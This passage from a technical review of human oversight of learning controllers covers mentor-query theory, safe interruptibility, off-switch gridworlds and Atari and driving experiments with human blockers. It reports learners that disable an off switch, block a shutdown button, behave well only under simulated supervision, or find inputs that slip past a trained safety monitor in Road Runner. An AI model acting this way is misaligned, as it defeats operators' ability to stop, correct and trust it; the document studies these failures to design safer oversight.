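This can be a bad assumption when distance is measured in plain coordinates. Two drone positions 20 centimetres apart, on either side of a tree's centre line, may require opposite turns. Plaut and colleagues respond that distance can be measured in any encoding of the situation, including one that places those two positions far apart. The learner doesn't need to know the encoding or the value of L, but it must be able to measure how far a new situation is from earlier ones.

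### Why a few queries are not enough in general

Their first theorem shows that, even with local generalisation, worst-case regret approaches 1 if the number of queries grows more slowly than the number of rounds. The learner is then almost certain not to survive, even though the mentor is certain to. This holds even if the learner knows L and the whole sequence of situations in advance.

The proof divides the interval from 0 to 1 into many equal sections. In each section one of two actions is perfectly safe, and knowing which one reveals nothing about the other sections. The wrong action is most dangerous in the middle of a section and harmless at its edges, so the payoffs remain consistent with local generalisation.

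With a million rounds, 10,000 sections, L = 1 and 1,000 queries, at least 9,000 sections never receive a query, and the learner can only guess there. Each wrong guess carries a risk of at most 1 in 20,000, and 1 in 40,000 on average. But the learner guesses wrong in roughly 450,000 rounds, so its chance of surviving is about 1 in 77,000. The example only works if the number of sections lies between the number of queries and the number of rounds. With a million sections, each wrong guess would carry so little risk that the learner would survive with a probability of at least 0.6.

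The mentor in this proof follows a rule with 10,000 unrelated parts. Few human skills are structured that way, so the theorem is better read as showing that some regularity in the mentor's behaviour is necessary than as a prediction about drones.

### When asking for help works

The positive theorem adds that regularity as an assumption. The learner is given a class of policies that contains the mentor's, and the class must be learnable in the standard online model, where catastrophe is impossible and the learner receives the right answer in every round. One sufficient condition is that the class has a finite Littlestone dimension, the number of mistakes that an adversary choosing the situations can force on the best possible learner. The other is that it has a finite VC dimension and the situations don't concentrate too heavily in a small region. The VC dimension is the largest number of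 situations for which the class contains every possible pattern of answers. For example, the class of rules "brake if the obstacle is closer than d", with one rule for each distance d, has VC dimension 1.

Under either condition, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm for which both regret and the rate of queries tend to zero. In each round it does the following:

1. With a small fixed probability, it queries the mentor and reduces the weight of every candidate policy that disagrees with the answer.
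2. It picks a policy, usually at random in proportion to the weights, and notes the action that this policy proposes.
3. It looks for an earlier situation, within a set distance, in which it asked for help as unfamiliar and the mentor chose that same action.
4. If it finds one, it takes the action. Otherwise it asks the mentor.

The random queries limit how often the learner disagrees with the mentor, and the distance check limits how dangerous each disagreement can be. For a million rounds in which each situation is described by one number, the theorem's settings are random queries in 10 per cent of rounds and a distance limit of 1/10,000. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the learner disagrees with the mentor about 100 times, with a risk of at most 1 in 10,000 each time. Multiplying these gives a total risk of at most about 1 per cent. The omitted factors can be large for a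 run of this length, so 1 per cent is not an estimate of the actual risk.

### Actions that change what comes next

Comparing the learner and the mentor in the same situations misses some of the harm of an irreversible mistake. After a learner steers into a dead end, the 2024 model compares it only with how the mentor would have done in that dead end.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) close this gap in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. In their setting, actions determine the next state, the learner cannot return from some states, and the environment never resets. They measure regret as the total reward the mentor would have earned on a separate run from the same start, minus the learner's total reward. If the mentor would have reached a state that gives a reward of 1 in every round, and the learner is stuck in one that gives 0, regret grows by 1 in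 every later round.

Their proof uses the fact that an algorithm that avoids catastrophe in the 2024 sense does so for every payoff function that satisfies local generalisation. Plaut and colleagues can therefore choose payoffs that represent the chances of moving to particular states. A learner that does nearly as well as the mentor on all of these payoffs must also reach nearly the same states with nearly the same probabilities. Its regret in reward is then at most T + 1 times its regret in the catastrophe model. The regret in the catastrophe model tends to zero, so the regret in reward is sublinear. Sublinear regret is a weaker standard, but it is acceptable here. Provided the mentor keeps earning reward, an early crash that ends all the learner's reward adds regret proportional to T, so a learner with sublinear regret can crash early only with vanishing probability.

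The result covers infinitely many states, which matters because a real machine almost never sees exactly the same state twice. But the number of queries over T steps can grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) when n numbers describe a state. The landing drone's observation has fifteen numbers, so, ignoring constants, the bound allows queries in 65 per cent of the first million steps (about 26 hours of flight). That share falls to 10 per cent only after 10^32 steps. A real learner might need far fewer queries, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that. Plaut and colleagues describe the rates as "only barely sublinear" for large n and say the algorithm is not ready for practical use.

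### Earlier work: a sane advisor and a pessimistic learner

Kosoy had already proved a regret bound for environments with traps, in a setting called delegative reinforcement learning. In each round, the learner either acts or delegates the choice to an advisor. The advisor must never take an action that destroys long-term value, and must take the best action with at least some small probability. An advisor who avoids traps but rarely chooses the best action therefore qualifies, and the learner can end up performing much better than the advisor.

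The learner starts with a finite list of hypotheses about the environment and the advisor. It samples one, follows the best policy under it for a while, and drops hypotheses that become too improbable. Before each action, it checks whether every remaining hypothesis gives the advisor some chance of taking that action. If not, it delegates the choice to the advisor. The number of delegations scales as the fourth root of the planning horizon, which is about 32 for a million steps, but this is multiplied by a factor that grows with the number of hypotheses N as N^1.5 or faster. The theorem also requires finitely many states and actions. *New paper* (2019), a summary by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, acknowledges that the models make "many unrealistic simplifying assumptions".

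The condition on the advisor is hard to meet when a catastrophe is already developing, the case Kosoy considers in *Catastrophe Mitigation Using DRL*. Every delay then carries some chance of permanent loss, so an advisor meets the condition only by taking the best countermeasure immediately. An operator who takes over a drone heading for a tree is in much the same position. Kosoy worked out a variant with weaker demands on the advisor. According to MIRI, the learner in this variant can mitigate catastrophes that the advisor could not mitigate alone.

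*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) assumes even less about the mentor's skill. The mentor's policy only has to be among those the learner considers possible. The learner assigns a probability to each of many world-models. It takes the most probable models until their probabilities add up to, say, 95 per cent, then chooses the policy with the best worst-case result across them. It defers to the mentor when the mentor seems likely to do much better, or when every option has a worst-case value of zero.

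The safety proof uses a copy of the true world-model in which reward is zero forever after some event E. As long as E has never happened, no observation can count against the copy, so a sufficiently pessimistic learner keeps it in the collection and avoids causing E. The probability that the learner is never the first to cause E approaches 1 as pessimism increases. Nobody has to describe E in advance, but it must be simple enough for the learner's world-models to detect. In the long run, the learner performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers to the mentor tends to zero. Cohen and Hutter give no rate for either result, and the general computation is intractable.

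Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, simplify the design. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the learner also believes that a reward of −L is possible, and it hands control to a mentor whenever its predicted value falls to −1. With L = 999, a predicted 0.2 per cent chance of permanent ruin is enough to trigger the handover. The learner also follows a mentor at random times, ever less often, to pick up good strategies. Over T steps, the number on which it performs noticeably worse than the best mentor grows roughly as T^(2/3). The learner is not computable, and it avoids harmless novelty as well as dangerous novelty.

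### Asking for help and being watched

All these models with a mentor describe robot-gated control. The learner recognises that it needs help before it acts, the human answers, and the answer takes effect in the same round. In the takeover loop, the controller acts unless the operator notices a problem without being asked for help.

A human mentor can find it harder to notice danger than to choose a safe action when asked. Cohen and Hutter warn that a mentor may not recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even one that the mentor would never have taken. Ebtekar and Cohen draw the same contrast between their approach and the Atari experiments of Saunders and colleagues, since the mentor in their approach has to know a safe action rather than recognise every catastrophic one. But the learner then has to recognise when it needs help. Plaut and colleagues assume that the learner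 measures distances between states perfectly, which they compare to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations. Nobody has built such a detector, and a controller that mistakes a new situation for a familiar one won't ask for help.

The models behind these theorems also assume that no time passes between a request and the mentor's answer. In practice, a correct request can still come too late, just as a takeover can when the landing drone is already near the ground.

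However, the negative theorem doesn't directly apply to an operator who watches all the time. It limits learners that receive input from the mentor in a vanishing share of rounds, whereas an attentive operator judges every action and signals approval by not intervening. This requires constant attention, which would count as a query in every round under the theory, even if takeovers became rare. And if the operator is distracted, not intervening no longer signals approval.

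A theory of takeovers has to account for such lapses. *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (2022) handles them much as *HAIM-DRL* does, and its bound also depends on how much the human tolerates the controller's exploration. The risk from these lapses accumulates over a long run. In the earlier example, an operator who stopped nine in ten fatal mistakes kept the chance of disaster to about 1 per cent over 100 steps. With the same operator, the chance rises to 9.5 per cent over 1,000 steps and to 63 per cent over 10,000 steps, or 16 minutes of flight for the landing drone. An operator with a constant miss rate can keep the risk low over long runs only if the controller proposes fatal actions less and less often.

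## Theory: whether a controller learns to avoid or provoke takeovers

The estimates so far use a fixed miss rate for the operator. In practice the rate depends partly on the controller, because some dangerous manoeuvres are harder to notice than others. If a takeover reduces the reward a controller learns from, training can favour behaviour that makes takeovers rarer without making the machine safer. Training can also favour behaviour that provokes takeovers, if they increase the reward.

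### How a takeover changes what a controller learns

A controller can learn to avoid or provoke takeovers through reinforcement learning, in which it tries out actions and gradually settles on those that earn the most reward over time. *Enter the Matrix* (Riedl and Harrison, 2017) describes a robot that earns reward for doing its task and occasionally acts at random to look for better actions. An operator sometimes stops it with a red button. In one trial, a random action blocks the way to the button. That trial lasts longer and earns more reward, so the robot becomes more likely to block the button again, even if it doesn't know what the button is for.

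Takeovers can also distort the task. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, give the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside, which matters more to its owners. Half the time it rains, and a human has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. So on average a trip outside earns only 0.5, and the robot learns to stay indoors.

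Leike, Martic and colleagues point out in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) that a learner can also gain from a shutdown. If shutting down gives a return of zero and continuing would give a negative return, the learner does better by triggering the shutdown. A controller that receives credit for the operator's actions has a similar reason to provoke takeovers, because a skilled operator may earn more reward than the controller can.

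### A warehouse with an off switch

Leike and colleagues built a small test of this problem, in which an agent crosses a grid that represents a warehouse. The agent gains 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 for each step, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. The direct path runs through a corridor cell that, half the time, holds the agent until the episode ends. The hold represents people switching the robot off to prevent collisions. A button elsewhere disables the hold, but the agent must take a longer path to press it.

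Suppose that the direct path takes 6 steps and the detour past the button takes 8. The returns are then:

- direct path without a hold: 50 − 6 = 44
- direct path with a hold: −100
- direct path on average: (44 − 100)/2 = −28
- detour: 50 − 8 = 42

A learner that counts the holds values the direct path at −28 and disabling the switch at 42, so it disables the switch. If it ignores the holds, it values the direct path at 44 and leaves the switch alone. Even rare holds create an incentive to disable the switch. If a hold occurs with probability p, the direct path's average return is 44 − 144p, which falls below 42 once p exceeds about 1.4 per cent.

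Compensating the learner for each hold could remedy this, but Riedl and Harrison warn that the right amount is hard to calculate. In this example the right amount is 144, which makes a held run worth as much as a free one. With less than 140 the learner still disables the switch, and with more than 144 it earns more from a hold than from reaching the goal.

Another proposal is to switch the learner's sensors and motor commands to a simulated copy of the workplace when the operator takes over, so that it continues to earn reward there. The simulation has to be very accurate, because a learner that finds the task easier there could learn to provoke takeovers. The learner also doesn't experience the operator's correction, so the method suits emergency stops better than takeovers meant to teach.

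### Safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong want a learner to behave as if nobody will interrupt it again. They call a learner safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions during training, its own policy approaches the best policy for the original task. This must hold for every rule about when to interrupt and every way of acting during the interruption.

They treat a takeover as a temporary change in the learner's actions, not as an event in its environment. In state s, the machine takes action a with probability

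θ_t · I(s) · π_INT(a|s) + (1 − θ_t · I(s)) · π(a|s)

Here π is the learner's policy, π_INT is the policy during a takeover, and I(s) is the probability that the situation calls for one. This resembles the switch in human-gated control but adds θ_t, the probability that the machine obeys the takeover signal at time t.

Q-learning, a standard algorithm, can ignore such takeovers. It stores an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step, it moves the estimate for the executed action towards

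r + γ · max_a′ Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, and γ determines how much later rewards count. In the warehouse, suppose that the corridor cell is three steps from the goal and that γ is 1:

1. The agent enters the cell, and the takeover forces it to move up, into a wall.
2. Q-learning lowers its estimate for moving up in that cell. Its estimate for moving left, towards the goal, stays at 50 − 3 = 47.
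3. The next time the agent enters the cell, Q-learning updates the value of that move using the best estimate in the cell, which is still 47.

The holds therefore never make the direct path look worse. Sarsa, a closely related algorithm, replaces the maximum with Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the machine actually takes next. Half the time, that action is the forced move into the wall. Its low value lowers the estimate for entering the cell, and then the estimates for earlier steps back to the start of the path, so Sarsa learns to avoid the corridor or press the button.

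Orseau and Armstrong use a choice between two actions to prove that Sarsa lacks the property. The first action always gives a reward of 0.9 and never leads to a takeover. The second gives 1 but leads to a state where, at least half the time, a takeover forces an action that gives no reward. If each reward counts half as much as the one before, the first action is worth 1.8, while the second is worth 2 without takeovers but less than 1.75 with them. Sarsa therefore learns to choose the first, even though the second is better without takeovers. To fix this, they change one term in the update so that a′ is drawn from the learner's own policy, whatever the machine actually does.

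Both guarantees require the learner to try every action in every state infinitely often, which is impossible if the operator always takes over in some state. So θ_t starts below 1 and rises towards it, for example as 1 − c/log t. With c = 1, the machine still ignores about 7 per cent of takeover signals after a million steps. A smaller c reduces that share but slows exploration. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues use similar schedules in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017). They note that their schedules allow for an operator who tries to interrupt at every step, so θ_t could rise faster in practical systems. Even so, any deliberate chance of ignoring a driver who is braking for a pedestrian is hard to justify.

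The proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa also assume that the learner can get from any state to any other, which excludes irreversible harm. Orseau and Armstrong extend the result to an idealised learner in all deterministic computable environments, including those with irreversible mistakes. However, no computer could run this learner, and a learner can meet their standard even after a crash.

### When several machines learn together

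A machine can also learn to prevent takeovers of another machine. El Mhamdi and colleagues imagine two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, who is riding in the front car, often takes control to brake, but not when Bob's car is close behind, because he fears a collision. Both cars get more reward for going fast, so Bob's car learns to follow too closely. Adam can still take control, but he is afraid to, even when there is snow on the road.

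Giving each car its own safely interruptible algorithm doesn't solve this. With several learners, the best policy for one depends on the others, so El Mhamdi and colleagues replace the requirement of eventual optimality with two conditions. The first is that takeovers must still allow unlimited exploration. The second is that, given the current estimates, state and action, the probability of each possible update must not depend on how often takeovers happen.

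Learners that observe everyone's actions meet both conditions if they use Q-learning and explore enough, but learners that observe only their own actions may not. Suppose that two machines each choose action 0 or 1, and both receive a reward of 1 if their choices match and 0 otherwise. The second machine currently prefers 1 but explores at random 20 per cent of the time, so it chooses 0 in 10 per cent of rounds. If its operator then forces it to choose 1 in 90 per cent of rounds, it chooses 0 in only 1 per cent. The first machine cannot detect these takeovers, but they affect what it learns because its own action 0 is now rewarded less often.

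El Mhamdi and colleagues solve this by signalling every takeover to all the machines and deleting those steps from the training data. Deletion is safe in their model because whether a takeover happens doesn't depend on the outcome of the step. Deleting steps because of where they led can introduce bias. For example, if engineers delete every step that ends at the edge of a cliff, the learner will treat the edge as unreachable.

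### What happened in the gridworlds

Leike and colleagues trained two neural-network learners in their warehouse, running each one 20 times for a million steps. A2C, which learns the value of the behaviour it follows, learned to press the button, but Rainbow, an elaborate form of Q-learning, did not. These results leave out the worst quarter of runs, so they describe training that went fairly well.

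Rainbow's result depended on the program storing the action the machine executed (up) rather than the one the learner proposed (left). If it had stored the proposed action, Rainbow would have learned that moving left often fails, and the holds would have lowered the value of the corridor.

A second gridworld shows a drawback of ignoring interference. The agent can drink whisky for a reward of 5, after which it moves at random most of the time and struggles to reach a prize of 50. Rainbow drinks it because Q-learning estimates what the best actions would earn, without accounting for how rarely the drunk agent can carry them out. With Sarsa's update rule, Rainbow avoids the whisky. A controller that ignores takeovers may likewise fail to allow for a fault in its own steering.

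*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) generalises the problem to any process that changes a learner's actions. Its model lets the change depend on the whole policy, so it also covers a supervisor who inspects a controller before allowing it to act. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026), a study of drone navigation, treats such research as the closest formal description of its overrides.

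To compare algorithms, Langlois and Everitt designed a task that the learner can perform in simulation or in reality. Doing the task properly earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 more in either. Before the learner acts in reality, a supervisor tests its policy in simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the run and the learner receives a penalty of 3. To ensure exploration, the environment reverses the learner's choice between simulation and reality 10 per cent of the time. A learner that chooses reality and always does the task properly therefore averages 1.8.

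| Algorithm | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? | Behaviour in the supervised task | Average return there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes | Chooses reality, exploits the flaw and has its runs aborted | −2.6 |
| Modified Sarsa | No | Yes | Same as Q-learning | −2.6 |
| Ordinary Sarsa | Yes | No | Chooses simulation, where nobody intervenes, and exploits the flaw | 0.6 |
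| Evolution strategies | Yes | No | Does the task properly in simulation and exploits the flaw in reality | 2.7 |

All 100 training runs of each algorithm on the supervised task produced the behaviour shown. Evolution strategies try whole policies and keep those with the highest total reward, so they can find any behaviour that gets past the supervisor. Orseau and Armstrong had left open whether such policy-search methods could easily be made safely interruptible. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and the modified Sarsa arguably preferable here, despite their low returns, because they make the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

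Leike and colleagues explained the gridworld results by whether an algorithm can learn about one policy while following another, which Q-learning can do and Sarsa can't. But the modified Sarsa learns only about its own policy and still ignores takeovers. According to Langlois and Everitt, whether an algorithm ignores takeovers depends on the objective it satisfies in the long run.

### Penalties for takeovers

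Some methods deliberately penalize takeovers, which is reasonable because a takeover usually means that the controller did something wrong. HACO, the driving method introduced earlier, adds a penalty for takeovers, and RLIF, a method for robots, uses takeovers as its reward signal. Safe interruptibility doesn't cover such penalties, because it protects a learner from changes to its actions, not from changes to its reward.

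In the warehouse, suppose the designer subtracts a penalty c from the learner's reward for each hold and assigns it to the move into the corridor cell. Q-learning then values the direct path at 44 − c/2 and learns to disable the switch once c exceeds 4. If the designer instead assigns the penalty to the forced move into the wall, it doesn't change what Q-learning learns to do, because the learned policy never chooses that move. A penalty therefore teaches the controller something only if it applies to the controller's own choices, and such a penalty also gives the controller a reason to avoid takeovers.

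Whether learning to avoid takeovers makes a robot safer depends on how it avoids them. Suppose a robot gets into danger on 10 per cent of its runs. The operator notices 95 per cent of these dangers and prevents an accident each time, while the rest end in accidents. Takeovers then happen on 9.5 per cent of runs and accidents on 0.5 per cent. If the robot learns to get into danger on only 4 per cent of runs, takeovers fall to 3.8 per cent and accidents to 0.2 per cent. But it might instead learn to approach from an angle where it gets into danger just as often and the operator notices only half the time. Takeovers would then fall to 5 per cent of runs, but accidents would rise tenfold to 5 per cent.

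Let d be the chance of danger on a run, q the chance that the operator notices, c the penalty for a takeover and K the penalty for an accident. The expected penalty per run is

d · [q · c + (1 − q) · K]

Reducing d always lowers it, but reducing q does so only if c is greater than K. A designer can therefore remove the incentive to escape notice by penalizing accidents more than takeovers. This is difficult in practice when takeovers are the only signal, because an accident that nobody notices in time then carries no penalty. It is also difficult when accidents are catastrophic, because the learner cannot be allowed to learn the penalty by having them.

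Langlois and Everitt cite experiments by Saunders and colleagues in which a learner found such a gap and came to produce inputs that defeated the Blocker, a trained classifier acting as overseer. Human operators have different weaknesses from a classifier, though.

### Whether imitation avoids the problem

The takeover loop in the landing experiment uses no reward, and its squared error does not depend on how many takeovers happen later. Training should therefore not favor a controller that avoids or provokes takeovers.

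*PARENTING* (Frye and Feige, 2019) tested a similar idea in the warehouse gridworld. Its learner asked a teacher which of two actions or recorded clips was better, and used supervised learning to predict the preferred actions. The learner trained on 50 such questions in each of 100 trials, and its preferred route never included the button.

The result supports the argument, but the teacher was a program with perfect judgement that never favoured avoiding an interruption. A human who watches only for collisions might see nothing wrong with a detour past the button, and imitation would then teach it. The test also used clips only one step long. Frye and Feige later use longer clips to let the learner outperform its teacher, and prove that under ideal conditions this amounts to value iteration, a standard way of maximising long-run reward. The learner then avoids the button only if the teacher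 disfavours pressing it.

Imitation can also leave a controller with mistakes that operators tend to miss, even though the controller has no incentive to escape notice. Suppose an operator notices one kind of mistake 95 per cent of the time and another kind half the time, and a single correction removes a mistake for good. After three occurrences, the chance that a mistake remains is 1 in 8,000 for the first kind and 1 in 8 for the second. Takeovers become rare, but the remaining mistakes are mostly of the second kind, which the operator often misses.

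Engineers can bring back the incentive to avoid takeovers when they choose between controllers. If they train twenty by imitation and release the one with the fewest takeovers, they are running a small version of the search that evolution strategies perform. This search favours safe controllers, but also controllers whose mistakes are hard to see.

### Switches that a machine cannot disable

Recent guidance addresses the problem through the design of the controls that operators use to interrupt an agent. After a meeting in Singapore in May 2026, an international group of scientists, companies and government institutes published a consensus on AI safety research, with ten principles for managing AI agents, software that carries out tasks by itself. The principle of interruptibility requires that human operators can safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and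 that the agent cannot tamper with the controls for doing this. Developers should therefore build the controls outside the agent's reasoning, and whoever runs the agent's environment should be able to undo the effects of the agent's actions.

This principle makes the learner unable to disable the switch, whereas safe interruptibility removes its reason to do so. In the warehouse, putting the button out of the agent's reach would be enough, whatever algorithm it used. The principle would not help Adam, whose brakes work but who is afraid to use them because of the car behind. The requirement to reverse an agent's actions cannot be met after a catastrophe, so the operator still has to notice the danger in time.

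## Simulation experiments in which a human blocks catastrophic actions

In a simulator, researchers can leave one learner unsupervised, count the catastrophes it causes, and compare it with a supervised one. Saunders and colleagues did this with Atari games in 2017 to test whether a learner can master a task without causing any catastrophes. A human overseer blocked dangerous actions at first, and the Blocker later replaced the human. More recent experiments, mostly in simulated driving, usually have no Blocker and train the controller directly on human takeovers.

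### Three Atari games

No outcome in an Atari game is really catastrophic, so Saunders and colleagues chose one in each game to treat as a catastrophe. In Pong, the paddle must not enter the zone at the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, the player must not shoot the barriers that protect it. In Road Runner, the bird must not die on the first level, which mostly means staying away from the coyote chasing it.

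The experiment had three stages:

1. For about 4.5 hours, one of the researchers oversaw an untrained learner in the slowed-down game. Each time the overseer replaced a catastrophic action with a safe one, the learner received a penalty in place of its reward. The program stored each situation and proposed action, along with whether the human had blocked it.
2. The researchers paused the game and trained the Blocker, a small image-recognition network, to make the same decisions.
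3. The Blocker replaced the human, and the game ran at normal speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

The Blocker computes a score for each proposed action and blocks the action if the score exceeds a threshold. Missing a catastrophe is much worse than blocking a safe action, so the threshold can start very low and rise only until the learner can learn the game. The Blocker did not have to find a safe replacement for each blocked action, because Saunders and colleagues used simpler rules, such as a fixed action that the human had specified. Later systems try to learn the replacement too. *Learning from Human Driving* (2026), which uses a driving simulator, counts a prediction as correct only if it correctly predicts both the need for an intervention and the human's action. On physical robots, *UniIntervene++* (2026) lets a learned program choose when to intervene and what correction to make, with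 human takeover as a backup.

Without oversight, the learner caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. When the human and then the Blocker oversaw it, it caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, oversight reduced deaths from one every 200 frames to one every 10,000, which fell short of the goal of zero.

Saunders and colleagues also tested the Pong Blocker on several learners with different designs, and on one that had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone. The Blocker stopped every attempt to enter the zone. However, Pong is an easy case because the danger depends on little more than the paddle's height.

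### How a learner got past the Blocker

Road Runner was harder partly because a learner can raise its score by dying. If the bird dies at the right moment, it repeats part of the first level, where a learner scores more than it can on the unfamiliar second level. The first version of the Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the learner found another. It moved along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the coyote. The death rate rose almost to that of the unsupervised learner.

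Saunders and colleagues think the Blocker failed because the corner looked different from the positions in its training images. The learner found this gap without needing any information about the Blocker. It tried actions partly at random, and whenever a fatal one got through and raised the score, training made that action more likely. Testing the Blocker on human decisions held back from its training offers little protection, because the learner can reach situations the human never saw.

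The researchers then checked the 20,000 frames used to train the Blocker and found labeling mistakes. After 20 minutes of corrections and a new round of training, the death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. Much of the failure therefore came from human error during the 4.5 hours of oversight.

### Why penalties alone did not work

Saunders and colleagues also tested whether penalties could make blocking unnecessary. They trained another learner that received the same kind of penalty but was not blocked after the period of human oversight. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything the learner could earn in an episode, so a catastrophe was never worthwhile. The learner caused far fewer catastrophes than an unsupervised one, but the rate did not appear to be falling to zero in any of the three games.

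In Pong, they traced this to catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses something it learned earlier in training. A learner that avoids the forbidden zone stops collecting examples of what happens there. Later updates can then make the learner more likely to enter the zone, until it does and is penalized again.

After the learner supervised by the Blocker had mastered Pong, the researchers counted how often it still attempted catastrophic actions. They varied whether it kept learning and whether it chose its actions partly at random.

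| Choice of action | Learning rate | Attempted catastrophes per episode (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Partly random | 0.0001 | 0.012 (0.004) |
| Always the most probable | 0.0001 | 0.079 (0.017) |
| Partly random | 0 | 0.003 (0.001) |
| Always the most probable | 0 | 0 (0) |

Random choice cannot be the main cause, because removing it while learning continued raised the rate to about one attempt in 13 episodes. Switching off learning reduced the rate with or without random choice. While learning continued, the probability the network assigned to a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and three in ten.

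Switching off learning is not a general solution. A frozen controller can't learn from later corrections, and if engineers freeze it when that probability happens to be high, the fault becomes permanent.

In a gridworld experiment in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a learner without a safeguard similarly learned to earn a reasonable reward but kept committing safety violations throughout training. A learner can also come to depend on its safeguard. *Guided by Guardrails* (2025) trained a simulated robot with a filter that corrected unsafe actions, and the robot learned to reach its goal but not to avoid obstacles by itself. The researchers therefore added a penalty that applied when the robot was near danger and did not act as the filter would. Such penalties can create unintended incentives, and the Pong results suggest that the learner may later forget what the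 penalty taught it.

### The cost of labelling rare dangers

Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time needed to train a Blocker as

C = t × ρ × N

where t is the time the human spends on each observation, ρ is the number of observations for each catastrophic one, and N is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120:

0.8 × 166 × 120 = 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours

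The cost was this low because the untrained learner kept trying to enter the forbidden zone. After about 200,000 frames it had learned to avoid the zone, and ρ rose to around 100,000. If the researchers had started with a learner that was already this careful, the same 120 examples would have taken

0.8 × 100,000 × 120 = 9.6 million seconds, or about 110 days

of continuous watching, which is more than 330 eight-hour working days. The time needed to find one example rises from just over two minutes to 22 hours.

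The safer a controller is, the longer a human must watch it to label its remaining dangers. This is awkward for real machines, because nobody wants to put an untrained controller on the road just to collect examples faster. Faster labelling would help only to a point. Saunders and colleagues assume that a human needs at least 0.1 seconds per observation, and even at that speed the labelling would take two weeks of continuous watching.

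Some dangers are also hard to reach. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, a learner of that period might have needed 100 million frames to visit every room with a ledge it could fall from. Saunders and colleagues estimate that a human would need at least a year to oversee that much training.

By this formula, a Blocker that learns from fewer examples would help by lowering N, and a learner that deliberately seeks out danger, preferably in simulation, would help by lowering ρ. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) takes the second approach, alternating between training its monitor and collecting more samples where failure is likely. Saunders and colleagues also suggest that the human could take breaks when the learner is far from danger, but the system must then never fail to call the human back.

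### A learner that predicts the results of its actions

In *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (2019), Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues tried to reduce the human's work by giving the learner a model of its environment. The model predicts the next state and reward for each action. The program uses it to simulate many random sequences of actions, picks the best one and carries out its first action. Successful runs then serve as a starting point for an ordinary reinforcement learner. A human blocks unsafe actions for the first 1,000 steps, and then a Blocker takes over.

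They tested this hybrid on two small gridworlds, one with fire squares and one on an island surrounded by water. The table gives the number of catastrophes during training.

| Method | Fire grid | Island |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learner | 162 | 188 |
| Ordinary learner with Blocker | 54 | 157 |
| Hybrid | 49 | 100 |
| Hybrid with Blocker | 7 | 22 |

Prakash and colleagues summarise this as a fivefold reduction. When both methods have a Blocker, the reduction is more than sevenfold in each gridworld. Without Blockers, it is about threefold on the fire grid and twofold on the island.

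The model also provided better training data for the Blocker, but this did not help it catch more unsafe actions, which matters most for safety. In tests on the island with four amounts of training data, the hybrid's Blocker agreed with the human 88 per cent of the time on average, compared with 69 per cent for the ordinary learner's. Prakash and colleagues write that the hybrid's Blocker also caught a larger share of the unsafe actions, but their figures average 98 per cent for the hybrid and 98.5 per cent for the ordinary learner, so the gain came from fewer unnecessary blocks.

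With 1,000 steps of human data, the hybrid's Blocker caught every unsafe action in the test set, but the learner still ended up in the water 22 times during training. Good test results did not guarantee safety in operation in Road Runner either.

### Takeovers in simulated driving

Saunders and colleagues had hoped for learners that need less experience. HACO, the method in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (2022), was a large step in that direction. The operator sits at a steering wheel and watches the controller drive in MetaDrive, a simulator that generates roads with traffic, cones and other obstacles. To take over, the operator presses a paddle beside the wheel.

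HACO has no Blocker and uses no reward from the simulator. It estimates a value for each action, and training raises the value of what the human did and lowers the value of what the controller proposed instead. At the start of each takeover, the controller also receives a penalty of

1 − cos φ

where φ is the angle between the two actions, each treated as an arrow with a steering and an acceleration component. The penalty is zero if both point the same way and 2 if they are opposite. When the researchers used a fixed penalty instead, the controller learned to stay parked. They suspect that people often take over slightly late, when the controller may already be doing the right thing, so a fixed penalty also punishes good actions.

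Training lasted 30,000 steps, or about 50 minutes, and involved 30 safety violations, mostly collisions with vehicles or obstacles. The human drove for 8,316 of those steps. On 50 new road layouts, the trained controller reached its destination without help in 83 per cent of runs. The best learner without a human succeeded in 82 per cent, but it needed a million steps and had about 2,760 violations.

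The unsupervised learner had about 90 times as many violations as HACO for the same success rate, mostly because it trained for longer. HACO had 1.0 violations per 1,000 steps and the unsupervised learner had 2.8. Neither comparison shows how many crashes the operator prevented, because the unsupervised learner spent most of its million steps driving better than it had at the start.

*Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (Peng, Mo and colleagues, 2025) also counts the crashes of a human driving alone, for comparison. The paper's method, PVP, gives the human's actions a value of +1 and the rejected actions −1, then spreads these values to earlier steps. The table shows results from MetaDrive, where the humans used a keyboard. HG-DAgger is the method of Kelly and colleagues, and TD3 is a standard reinforcement learner.

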